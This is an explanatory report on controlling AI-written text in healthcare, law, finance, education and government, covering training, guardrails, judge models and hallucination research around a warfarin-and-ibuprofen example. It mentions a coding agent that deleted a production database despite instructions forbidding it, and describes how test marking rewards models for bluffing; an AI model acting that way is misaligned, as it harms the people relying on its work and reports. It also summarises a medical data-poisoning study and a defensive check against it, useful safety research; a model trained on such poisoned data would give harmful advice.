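# Controlling what AI systems write in healthcare, law, finance, education and government

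## What output control is and why these five sectors are regulated

Output control is any measure that determines, when a language model produces a text, whether the text is released as written, changed before release, withheld or sent to a person for review first. A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of writing and uses them to continue the text it is given. Hospitals, law firms, investment companies, schools and government offices now use these models to draft clinical notes, court filings, client letters, tutoring messages and replies to citizens. Laws governed these kinds of text long before software could write them, and still require someone to answer for them.

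A patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a pharmacy's chatbot which painkiller to take for a sore back. The draft answer recommends ibuprofen, which is dangerous with warfarin. *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), tells patients to avoid ibuprofen and aspirin unless a doctor has agreed, because both raise the chance of bleeding. It gives paracetamol as the safe choice, at the lowest dose that controls the pain. Harvard Health's *Arthritis pain relief while taking warfarin* explains that ibuprofen can erode the stomach's protective lining and also hinders clotting by a different route from warfarin.

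Although the patient is invented, PC Chat is a real service from the company that owns the Canadian pharmacy chain Shoppers Drug Mart. It took more than 100,000 questions in its first week, according to CP24's *Loblaw's PC Health launches chatbot as more people turn to AI* (2026). The American chain CVS hopes to bring more than 90 million people onto its own service, according to Axios' *CVS wants to become the AI front door to health care* (2026).

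The error in the ibuprofen draft is cruder than most real ones. In *ChatGPT and Gemini in warfarin counseling*, Erkan, Rahman and colleagues (2025) put forty common patient questions to two chatbots in July 2025 and had four heart surgeons score the replies. Both chatbots averaged about 4.5 out of 5. Harmful or plainly wrong advice was rare, and missing safety warnings were among the most common faults. None of the questions concerned painkillers, and newer models have since replaced both of those tested. In *Evaluation of large language model responses to patient questions*, Khan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) also found omissions. When asked about alcohol and warfarin, Gemini replied accurately but gave no safe limit and did not warn about binge drinking. Reviewers scored the reply 3 out of 5 for completeness. A realistic bad answer about back pain might therefore list paracetamol and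 ibuprofen as the usual options and leave out the bleeding risk.

### Four places to stop the answer

The earliest place to control the output is in the training data and the model. The developer could have prevented the bad draft by choosing texts that state the interaction correctly or by training the model further on pharmacists' replies.

Failing that, software could check the generated text before the patient sees it. This is an output check, which most engineers call a guardrail. Some checks look for words on a list. Others use a judge model, which is a language model that decides whether another model's output meets stated criteria. Abstention is when the system then withholds all or part of the answer because it cannot support the draft's claims.

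A pharmacist could also read the draft. In this kind of control, called professional review, a qualified person examines the output and takes responsibility for it before anyone uses it. Or perhaps a chatbot should not answer the question at all. The pharmacy, a professional body or a legislature could prohibit chatbots from recommending medicines to people on blood thinners. The software would then send the patient to the pharmacy counter without drafting anything.

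All four depend on having the right facts, which the patient may not supply. *Why patients fail to seek information on OTC product interactions* quotes people on a newer class of blood thinner who saw no need to look up painkillers they had taken before. If the patient asks only about a sore back, ibuprofen is an ordinary answer, and a check of only the question and the draft would not flag it. PC Chat lets customers link their pharmacy records, which would show the warfarin, but it also lets them chat anonymously. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* warns that medicine recommendations made without complete clinical data may lead more people to treat themselves inappropriately.

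### How a model comes to write the answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build these systems. They first collect and clean a vast quantity of text. In pre-training, the model typically predicts what comes next in that text, and an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, whenever the prediction is wrong. In post-training, developers refine the model with chosen examples, or with rewards for answers that people prefer. A company then combines the model with other parts, such as a chat window, a search tool and filters, and puts the product into use. Each use of the trained model is called inference, and the moment of use is called inference time. When a patient asks a question, the model continues that text without changing its weights.

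The model continues the text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. According to *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), the software computes a probability for each possible next token and then makes a weighted random choice. Suppose that after "for back pain you can take" the model gives paracetamol a probability of 80% and ibuprofen 20%. About one patient in five will read "ibuprofen", though the question and the model are the same. A setting called temperature, T, changes the odds. The software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. The share of ibuprofen falls to about 6% at T = 0.5 and rises to a third at T = 2. When T is set to zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

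At temperature zero, a model should give the same answer to the same request every time, but on ordinary servers it does not. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a model received one request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because a server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The chip rounds as it adds, so a different order gives a slightly different sum, which can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) repeats this account and adds that the usual explanation, rounding on its own, is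 incomplete. The Thinking Machines engineers rewrote the calculations so that group size no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test, the fix raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42 at best.

A tester who asks the warfarin question once and gets a good reply has therefore seen only one of the many replies the chatbot could give. Repeatability would make testing easier, but it would not make the answer right, because a chatbot that always gives the same answer can still recommend ibuprofen to everybody, including people who take warfarin.

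In retrieval, the software searches a chosen collection, such as a pharmacy's medicine leaflets, and gives the model the relevant documents along with the question. An executive of the company behind PC Chat said in the Canadian Press report republished by CP24 that the chatbot's medicine information comes from product monographs, the official descriptions of each drug. An output is grounded if the supplied documents support each of its claims, but retrieval doesn't guarantee this. *Spyre-Accelerated Retrieval-Augmented Generation on IBM LinuxONE* (2026) describes a business system with a check that compares each claim with the retrieved passages. The check flagged roughly 12–15% of the claims that a small model, Granite 8B, wrote without filtering. A grounded answer can also be unsafe. For example, a draft may repeat a leaflet's statement that ibuprofen relieves pain. The statement is correct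 and fully supported, but the draft is still wrong for a patient taking warfarin.

### What makes a sector regulated

In this report, a text belongs to a regulated sector when it meets four conditions: the writer owes a duty to the person who receives it; content rules, which are legal or professional requirements, govern what it must, may or must not say; some person or body is answerable for it; and a regulator or court can act when it falls short. A model's bad restaurant recommendation is outside this definition because no regulator would act on it.

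Finance shows all four clearly. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that American investment advisers must serve their client's best interest and that brokers' communications must be "fair and balanced". A supervisor may have to approve a mass communication before it goes out, and the firm may have to file it with a regulator. Gehrmann and colleagues, most of whom work at the financial data company Bloomberg, add that lawmakers often write such rules to be neutral about technology. A rule written that way covers a misleading letter whether a broker or a program wrote it.

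Much regulation aimed at AI itself works differently. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the rules that set thresholds of computing power, including those in the EU's AI Act, and found that they base duties on the computation used to train a model and do not cover inference. A pharmacy could run a model that complies with all of these rules and still send out the ibuprofen answer, which would break a rule about medicines advice.

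| Sector | One duty | A typical failure in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Give advice that is safe for this patient | The answer recommends ibuprofen and omits the bleeding risk |
| Legal drafting | Do not mislead the court | The filing cites a judgment that does not exist |
| Financial advice | Present an investment fairly | The letter gives the likely gain and omits the risk of loss |
| Education | Help the pupil learn | The tutoring message hands over the finished answer |
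| Government communications | Tell people correctly what they are entitled to | The reply states last year's income limit for a benefit |

Two of these failures are omissions, which are harder for software to find than a forbidden phrase. The false citation and the pupil's answer are also hard to detect, because the citation looks exactly like a real one and the answer may be entirely correct.

### How to measure a check

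Three figures describe how well an output check works. Suppose a pharmacy runs 1,000 draft answers through its check, and pharmacists have already found that 50 of them are defective. The check flags 40 of those 50, along with 95 of the 950 sound drafts.

Recall is the share of defective outputs that the check catches. Here it catches 40 out of 50, or 80%, and the other ten reach patients. The false positive rate is the share of sound outputs that the check wrongly flags, which is 95 out of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are defective, which is 40 out of 135, or about 30%.

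Precision depends heavily on how common defects are. If a better model writes only 10 defective drafts in 1,000, the same check, with the same recall and false positive rate, catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 99 sound drafts, so precision drops to about 7%. At the volume of PC Chat's first week, 100,000 questions, the check would release 200 defective answers and stop 9,900 sound ones. These error rates are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any check on rare faults, and it means that as the model improves, a larger proportion of the flags people handle are false alarms.

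Designers can usually improve one figure by worsening another. A filter that blocks every answer containing the word "ibuprofen" would have caught the draft for the warfarin patient. But it would also block the NHS's advice, which names ibuprofen to warn against it, and it would allow a draft recommending Advil, a brand of the same drug.

### Where opinion divides

There are five main views on how to control what AI systems write. Some people expect better training to make other controls largely unnecessary. Others want software to check every output, or a qualified person to be accountable for every output. A fourth group would bar AI systems from producing certain texts at all. A fifth would keep controls few, because each one delays or withholds some acceptable answers. The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it is about facts.

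Some of a sector's rules are easy to turn into tests, such as "no ibuprofen with warfarin", but others, such as "fair and balanced", are not. In an opinion piece, *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski of the company Luminos.AI argue that legal risk usually lies in context, which generic filters miss. Gehrmann and colleagues found that general-purpose guardrails failed to detect most of the financial risks they tested. *ExpGuard* (2026) attributes such failures to a lack of specialist knowledge, a more hopeful diagnosis because developers can train a check on material from finance, healthcare and law.

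Even a well-written test may be unreliable. Some newer checks accept written rules at inference time, so they don't need retraining when a rule changes. *LPG* (2026) found that merely reordering the list of rules changed the accuracy of one type of check by up to 7.4 percentage points. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that perfect enforcement cannot be guaranteed in general, though software can enforce some particular policies exactly. The proof does not show how often errors occur in practice.

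Reviewers make mistakes too. In *Assessment of community pharmacists' knowledge, attitudes, awareness, and practice-related responses*, a survey in the northern West Bank, 69.9% of pharmacists correctly answered that ibuprofen is unsafe with the newer blood thinners. The survey quizzed pharmacists rather than observing them at work with reference books to hand, and it did not ask about ibuprofen with warfarin, but it gives reason to doubt that a pharmacist will always catch an error. However, Paola (2026) reported in *AI chatbots 'insufficient' source for meds info* that specialist pharmacists answered medicines questions more accurately and completely than Copilot and Gemini did.

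Withholding answers also causes harm, which is harder to count. One patient in the study of people on newer blood thinners said it took about three months to get a doctor's appointment. If a chatbot declines to discuss painkillers, such a patient may take whatever is at home, which could be ibuprofen, a drug that raises the risk of bleeding in people on blood thinners.

The last question is whether anyone can certify the result. An assurance regime is a set of rules and bodies that require someone to show, before or after use, that a product or process meets a standard. A certifier of the pharmacy chatbot would have to vouch for a product that can give different answers to the same question an hour apart, and whose model the supplier may replace soon after the test.

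## The view that better training is enough

The surest way to keep defective text from reaching a patient or a court is to use a model that doesn't write it. Supporters of better training expect errors to disappear as developers train models on more reliable documents, fine-tune them (train them further on material from a particular field) and release more capable ones. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) lean this way in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, suggesting that many safety gaps may shrink if developers build in healthcare-specific fine-tuning and real-time feedback early.

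The best evidence for this view comes from medicine. In *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) attribute large gains in Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2, two models for answering medical questions, to medical adaptation. On some measures, physicians rated the models' answers as good as those of other physicians. Leading models now score near the maximum on questions like those on licensing exams, though Patil and colleagues warn that the training data may include public exam material.

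Diagnosis is a harder test than an exam. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science* (Microsoft AI, *Building Medical Superintelligence*, 2026). In this system, several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, asking for details of a simulated case, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

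IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that much of the improvement comes from stronger underlying models, which the panel then amplifies. The study may therefore support later controls less than the panel's debate at inference time might suggest. The panel's own gains are limited on emergency cases, according to a French report, Begeek's *DxO* (2026). An earlier *Science* study also supports the case for stronger models. OpenAI's o1 model, working without Microsoft's panel, outperformed physicians on diagnostic reasoning, including on real emergency cases, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026).

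If the model is this much better than the person or program checking it, the check may make the results worse. If a physician in Microsoft's study reviewed every diagnosis the model made and substituted their own whenever they disagreed, accuracy on the hard cases would fall from 83% to 36%. Patil and colleagues describe the same pattern in real trials, where a clinician working with a model can do worse than the model alone.

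That is a serious argument, but it assumes that a checker must be able to do the whole task better than the model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that producing a valid answer is in a sense harder than judging whether a given answer is valid. A narrow tool can also outperform a more broadly capable model at the task the tool was built for. Artsi and colleagues describe a comparison of GPT-4 with three drug-interaction databases on real patients' medication lists. The databases identified 280 clinically relevant interactions and GPT-4 identified 80. When the researchers asked specifically about one dangerous effect on heart rhythm, the databases found 85 cases and GPT-4 found 19. GPT-4 is an old model, and its successors may do better.

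Microsoft's system also made errors that checking might have caught, missing 17% of the hard cases and 20% of the typical ones. EconoTimes notes that the study used simulations, left out the specialist teams who would normally see such patients, and did not measure health outcomes. Microsoft plans a hospital study. Even when the diagnosis is correct, a letter to the patient may also need a warning or a dose limit to be lawful and safe.

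### Why correct data do not guarantee correct text

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that removing every false statement from the training data would not eliminate hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods. A model that has learned to predict the remaining text well will still produce a certain kind of hallucination at a predictable rate.

The proof relies on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to the pieces of information in a model's text. Pre-training tends to produce calibrated models because correcting a mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies improves the model's predictions.

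Some facts, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern, and new text will mention some that were not in the training data. A statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates their share in new text as roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays in new text will be new to the model. To match real text, a calibrated model therefore puts about 20% of its probability on birthdays absent from its data. But nothing in the data distinguishes the true date from the 364 false ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false dates.

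In Kalai and Vempala's simplest version, the following holds for at least 99% of possible training sets, where n is the number of training documents:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of plausible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The last two terms are tiny when the training set is large and falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. For birthdays, however, one of them is 300/364, or about 0.82, which is larger than the 20%, so the formula sets no minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues later replaced that term with a much smaller one, 2/364 for birthdays, and extended the proof to models that receive questions and can reply "I don't know". With 100 million training examples, their version gives a minimum error rate of about 18%, less any miscalibration.

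Both proofs rely on simplifying assumptions. Kalai and Vempala assume that documents are error-free, drawn independently and contain at most one fact each, and that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) adds that, without a further assumption about how probable individual facts are, a large enough training set makes the original bound trivial. Kalai and colleagues expect the mistakes in real training data to push error rates higher.

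The result is also narrower than the title of the 2023 paper suggests, and Kalai and Vempala say that it does not make hallucination inevitable. They find no statistical reason for a model to err on facts that appear repeatedly, or on matters that follow rules, such as arithmetic. The warning against taking ibuprofen with warfarin appears in many places, so the bound does not explain errors about it. It does not explain invented references to books and articles either, and the same reasoning should apply to a much-cited court judgment. Better training could in principle remove these errors. The bound applies to details that someone wrote down only once, such as an unremarkable entry in the minutes of a public meeting.

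It also applies only to models that have only been pre-trained. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed database and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Yet models still guess after post-training, even though developers try to stop them. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

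Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers mark tests. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% likely to be right therefore gains, on average, a tenth of a point by guessing. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine were marked this way. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests reward bluffing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) presents a version of this account and describes the problem as persisting in state-of-the-art models.

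Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold in the question and deduct points for mistakes. At a threshold of 90%, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine. A model that is 60% likely to be right would lose three points on average by answering (0.6 − 9 × 0.4), so it does better to abstain. This supports the case for training, because the fault lies in marking schemes, which people can change. But the right threshold depends on the harm a mistake would do, which differs between uses and users. A developer who trains one model for everybody cannot set a threshold that suits both the warfarin patient and the restaurant-goer, so a hospital or a bank would still have to choose its own when it deploys the model.

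### What training cannot have seen

Kalai and Vempala's proof assumes an unchanging world. Benefit limits, drug prices and clinical guidance change, while a model's weights stay fixed after training. A new limit is also harder to learn in the next round of training, because the old figure may appear on thousands of pages and the new one on a handful. Kalai and Vempala make a similar exception for very recent publications, which other documents do not yet mention.

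A developer can retrain more often, though Kalai and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on new information first reduced hallucinations and later increased them. Even a fully up-to-date model could give the wrong figure, because someone appealing against last year's benefit decision needs last year's limit. The usual solution is to look up the relevant rule when the question arrives, which is sensible but is a control at inference time rather than an improvement in training.

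Whether a sentence is acceptable also depends on the writer, the reader and the occasion. "This fund suits your needs" may be sound advice from an adviser who has studied the client's finances, but misleading in a letter to 10,000 strangers. Training data can include examples of both uses without including the facts about a particular client. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in general terms by excluding from their definition of an error cases that nobody could judge from the question and answer alone.

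Some medical abbreviations and units vary by country. Artsi and colleagues note that "OD" on a British prescription means once daily, whereas in North America it refers to the right eye. British and American laboratories also report HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, in different units, and a careless conversion can reverse a treatment decision. Cleaning the training data would not give "OD" a single correct meaning, because the meaning depends on the country.

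A capable model can often take a patient's details into account if they are in the prompt, but irrelevant details can also change its recommendations. Artsi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, repeating each with 32 social profiles while keeping the clinical facts the same. Across more than 1.7 million outputs, the recommendations varied with social details that should not have mattered. The models suggested mental health assessments for patients labelled as LGBTQIA+ six to seven times as often as was clinically justified. Model size did not predict the amount of bias, which counts against the expectation that larger models will solve the problem on their own. An output check has no advantage here unless someone gives it the same record and specifies which details matter.

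Much of what a model works from arrives only when someone uses it. A doctor supplies a patient's notes, a search tool retrieves a regulation, and a citizen asks about a grant that does not exist. The developer has seen none of this. In another study that Artsi and colleagues summarise, researchers had GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4 write discharge summaries for 100 emergency visits:

| Share of summaries | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
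|---|---|---|
| Free of errors | 10% | 33% |
| With inaccuracies | 36% | 10% |
| With invented content | 64% | 42% |
| With clinically relevant omissions | 50% | 47% |

The better model made far fewer factual errors than the other but left out almost as much. It also filled in redacted parts of the record, in one case with a headache. Both models are now several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. Newer models may still improve unevenly, since a gain in accuracy need not bring an equal gain in completeness.

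Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must contradict a document it has been given, because software can compare each draft with the document and discard drafts that contradict it. Such a comparison is an output check, and retrieval does not remove the need for one. Patil and colleagues want institutions to test whether the retrieved sources are good, current and faithfully cited. When a search finds nothing useful, a model whose training rewarded guessing may still guess.

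### A fault in the data that tests missed

The arguments so far assume that the developer's training data is clean, which may be too favorable an assumption. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated deliberate tampering with The Pile, a popular collection of training text, by replacing one in every 100,000 training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to produce harmful medical errors, and Artsi and colleagues put the increase in harmful output at 4.8%. Yet the corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the standard tests for medical models.

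The equal test scores are the more troubling result for a hospital choosing a product, because they would have given it no reason to prefer the clean model.

The same team built a check that worked on the output instead. The software compared the relations in a model's text, such as which drug treats which disease, with those in a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, but roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. Artsi and colleagues give its precision as 81.3%, while the combined score of 85.7% in Alber and colleagues' abstract implies a figure nearer 80%.

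The check would be less precise in a service where harm is rare. If half of the test passages were harmful, a precision of 81.3% means the check wrongly flagged about 21% of the sound ones. At that rate, only about 4% of the check's flags would be right in a service where one answer in 100 is harmful. A graph of general medical relations also contains nothing about the individual patient. Still, the check didn't depend on knowing where the bad data were, and someone can correct an entry in the graph without retraining a model.

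It is uncertain how far the tampering result applies to current products. Alber and colleagues had to train models for the experiment, which in practice means models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and they published in February 2025. A larger model is trained on more correct text about each subject, and its developer may filter the data more carefully. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that post-training reduces common misconceptions learned from training data. The 0.001% figure is therefore a poor guide to the risk in a 2026 model. The warning about tests depends less on model size, because any test can reveal only the errors its questions cover.

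### What training does better than a later check

A check can stop a wrong diagnosis but cannot supply the right one. If the draft for the warfarin patient lacks a bleeding warning, software may notice, but a model or a person still has to write the warning. If a weak model's answers have to pass a strict filter, the patient gets one refusal after another. Microsoft's results came mostly from the models' ability to diagnose the patient, which no filter would have added.

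Some faults disappear when the model improves. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three every time. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company trained to reason in steps, spells the word out and reliably counts one. A developer could have written a check for letter counting, and then another for the next weakness, but the better model made the letter-counting check unnecessary.

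Training can also use information that a reader of the finished text lacks. Kalai and colleagues cite findings that the numbers a model computes while working on an answer contain signals of whether the answer is accurate. Post-training that rewarded the model for abstaining when it should could teach it to use those signals to decide when to say "I don't know". Someone checking only the final sentence would see the same confident wording whether the model had strong grounds or none.

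Some conversations are beyond the reach of any institution's checks. Patil and colleagues observe that much of the real-world medical use of language models consists of patients consulting general consumer chatbots directly, outside any clinical system. A hospital can screen every message its own software sends and still have no influence over what a chatbot tells its patients at home. The quality of those answers depends heavily on how the developer trained the model.

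## The view that software should check every output

An institution that runs its own service can use software to check each output before the reader sees it. Supporters expect models to improve, but they don't want the model that wrote an answer to be the only safeguard against errors in it.

A separate check is quicker to update than a model. When a benefit's income limit changes, someone edits one rule or one entry in a table. The check also stays in place when the institution changes models. In *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) tested a compliance monitor on agents, which are models that can operate other software. They chose agents that never refuse a request, because a supplier's update can remove refusals that a service relies on. An auditor can also test a check on its own, by running known good and bad drafts through it, and can read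 its record of which rule each answer passed or failed.

The simpler alternative is to put every rule in the model's instructions. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) argues that this fails as the rules accumulate. Pitis and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which models followed more than 90% of instructions given one at a time, but fewer than 60% when given six at once. Newer models may do better, but a real service can have far more than six rules. Pitis and colleagues estimate that about 2,100 legal provisions applied to MyCity, New York City's chatbot for businesses. The figure is rough because they had a language model list 141 legal frameworks and count the provisions in only 30 of them. Instructions also leave no record of which rules the model followed, and some failures do serious damage. In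 April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's production database although its instructions forbade destructive operations.

### From the question to the log

*Spyre-Accelerated Retrieval-Augmented Generation on IBM LinuxONE* sets out a complete sequence of controls for banks and other regulated firms, and shows clearly where each one goes. IBM employees wrote the paper, IBM sells the hardware, and the speed figures are estimates.

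The first step is routing, in which a small classifier sorts each question by type. A question such as "What is my account balance?" goes to a database instead of a language model. If the classifier's confidence is below 0.85, the system either asks the user to rephrase the question or rewrites it. An institution can also use this step to divert questions it doesn't want a model to answer. OpenAI's *How to implement LLM guardrails* (2023) suggests saving time by checking the question while the main model drafts an answer, and discarding the draft if the question fails.

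The system then searches only approved collections and drops any passage that the user has no right to see. Banks, for example, must keep some information from passing between their advisory and trading divisions. If the model never receives a trading document, nobody has to detect its contents in an answer to an adviser. *A Locally Executable AI System for Improving Preoperative Patient Communication* (2025) describes a stricter design, which answers clinical questions from an institution's own list of questions and answers and generates no free text for them. This prevents invented content, but a patient whose question is not on the list gets no answer.

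The choice of collection affects safety as well as accuracy. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, compared how often texts name the conditions a drug treats and the conditions that rule it out (its contraindications). Across 574 drugs, Wikipedia articles and research abstracts together named 29% of the sampled uses but only 16% of the contraindications. Official American drug labels, available for 472 of the drugs, named uses and contraindications about equally often. The researchers then gave three small open models a passage from the label in place of general prose. Accuracy on questions about contraindications rose from 40% to 56% when the label named the condition, and fell by about five points when it did not. Retrieving the right part of the label also matters. The "Contraindications" section named only 2.6% of the sampled contraindications, while the whole label named 22.9%,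 because most of the warnings are in other sections.

When the model then writes its answer, the system can make it fill in a form. If the form has separate fields for the medicine, the dose and the people who should avoid it, a later check can find the dose without searching a paragraph. *ATLAS-RTC* (Cruz, 2026) describes software that enforces such a form during generation. Before the model chooses each token, the software lowers or removes the probability of tokens that would break the form, and it can go back a few tokens if the text has already gone wrong. In a small test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of first attempts that fitted the required form rose from 57% to 77%. Cruz says the method does not ensure factual accuracy, so a correctly completed form can still recommend the wrong painkiller.

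After checking a draft, the IBM design can delete an unsupported claim, mark it "not verified" or send it to a human reviewer. Deletion can make a draft less safe. If a draft says that ibuprofen is suitable unless you take a blood thinner, and the retrieved passage does not mention blood thinners, a system that deletes unsupported claims would delete the warning and keep the recommendation. The system can instead ask for a new draft. *VeriSim* (2026), a simulator that plays patients to test medical AI, rewrites a whole reply if any claim in it conflicts with the patient's record.

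A model can also decline to answer, but designers who make it refuse less often may cause it to add more unsupported material. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a retrieval system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, whose developers changed the model's instructions because it was refusing too often. In a faithfulness test of one model, the number of answers that failed because the model refused fell from 27 to 7 after the change, while the number that failed because it added unsupported material rose from 28 to 55.

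Finally, the system writes a log, which in the IBM design records the model's version and instructions, the documents retrieved, the results of the groundedness check and the time of each step. The design also sends text to users while the model is still writing, which makes the service feel faster. But no check can withhold a sentence the user has already read, so a regulated service would have to hold each answer until its checks had finished.

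### Rules and classifiers

The simplest checks look for fixed patterns in a draft or add required wording to it. They need only the text and a list, and they take very little computing power. *MDIA* (2026), a system for medical questions and writing tasks, can add a Kiswahili warning to a translated leaflet that recommends loperamide, a diarrhoea medicine, to a patient with a fever. Inserted wording is more reliable than generated wording because the software adds the same approved sentence every time.

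Pattern rules make mistakes because they ignore a text's purpose. Kahani and colleagues tested a keyword filter for sensitive personal data on a simulated bank's service for new customers. It blocked 98% of ordinary requests, because opening an account requires identity documents. It also blocked none of the marketing messages that customers had not consented to.

A trained classifier receives text and returns a label. Because it learned from labelled examples, it can recognise a threat or an insult in words that no list contains. The usual safety classifiers are fast, but Pitis and colleagues note that they use a fixed set of 6 to 14 categories of harm. These categories rarely cover professional duties.

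Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuardBench*, test such classifiers on fictional prescriptions. They generated 5,001, each with a 20-field patient profile, and kept 11 drugs out of the training data for the final test. WildGuard, an off-the-shelf safety classifier, flagged 0.5% of the unsafe prescriptions. Llama Guard 2, from Meta, flagged 97% of them but also 80% of the safe ones. The comparison puts both at a disadvantage, since their developers built them to detect things like violent or hateful content.

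After further training on the profiles, one version of Llama Guard 2 caught 96% of the unsafe prescriptions and wrongly flagged 9% of the safe ones. When the tested models were given the same training without the profiles, they were 12 to 20 percentage points less accurate, so most of the benefit came from information about the patient. The gain is less certain outside the benchmark. On data from real patients, only 27–41% of the specific risks the trained models named were correct, though the reference labels were unreliable.

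### Judge models that apply written rules

A judge model receives the draft, the conversation and a set of rules in plain language. It may judge the draft on a general impression instead of applying the rules.

*LPG* tests for this by removing from the list the one rule that a text breaks, so the correct verdict becomes "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a judge built for custom rules, changed its verdict in only 36% of cases. A smaller general-purpose model that reasoned at length before answering changed its verdict in 82%, but took more than eight seconds per text on average.

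*LPG* is named after its latent policy guardrail, a system that aims to get the benefit of that reasoning in less time. It replaces the written reasoning with ten internal steps that never become words, then outputs a verdict and the number of any broken rule, which takes about three-quarters of a second in total. Its accuracy averaged 84.5% across two tests. It scored 97% on the one that closely resembled its training data and 72.2% on the harder one, which used conversations with about 14 rules each, some shuffled and some removed. DynaGuard-8B scored nearly the same on the harder test, at 71.8%. Leaving the reasoning unwritten also weakens the record, because an auditor can see which rule the system cited but not why.

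Pitis and colleagues instead use a verifier that gives a separate verdict for each rule. A person or another model first rewrites the rules as questions that someone could answer from the text alone. "Does the response cite the regulation it is applying?" is suitable, but a question about compliance with all relevant securities rules is too broad. The verifier processes the conversation and the draft once, then answers each question separately with yes, no or not applicable. The order of the questions therefore cannot affect the verdicts, as it can with other judges. On one high-end chip, the verifier answers 1,000 questions about a text of some 4,000 tokens in 1.8 seconds.

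On invented conversations with rules from European and American law, the verifier was 88.8% accurate after training on similar examples. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, without that training, was 83.9% accurate. On new conversations about healthcare and payments, which added two sets of rules, the verifier was 77.7% accurate and GPT-5.4 75.5%.

Pitis and colleagues also tested their verifier on 50 real telephone calls about insurance benefits. Before training on similar calls, it did no better than a program that always answers yes. Training raised its accuracy, and that of two variants, to between 83% and 87%. Yet these versions passed 19–26% of the violations, usually with high confidence, which undermines the common plan of sending only uncertain cases to a person. When the researchers simulated a review of the 30% of calls with the least certain verdicts, the share of rule-breaking calls with at least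 one violation caught rose only from 84.7% to 87.4%. They conclude that the verifier is suited to monitoring and escalation but should not enforce rules by itself.

The small verifier may be more useful as a first stage that selects rules for a larger judge to check. On the unaltered version of the conversations with about 14 rules each, a larger judge scored 0.922 on a combined measure of precision and recall when it received all the rules, and 0.946 when it received only the three that the small verifier rated most likely to be broken.

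Someone must also choose the score at which a judge blocks an answer. The example in OpenAI's tutorial scores each answer from 1 to 5 for advice about particular breeds of dog or cat, and blocks any answer that scores 3 or more. The tutorial includes a request for general advice for a new dog owner as an example that should pass, but in the published results the answer scores 3 and the system blocks it.

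### Matching claims to sources and tables

A groundedness test checks a draft against the documents that the model received. Software splits the draft into separate claims, and a judge model compares each claim with the documents. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) prints the instructions for one such judge, which must label every claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed. The judge may not use outside medical knowledge to decide whether a claim is plausible. It must also treat certainty as part of the claim, so "the patient has pneumonia" contradicts a note that only raises pneumonia as a possibility.

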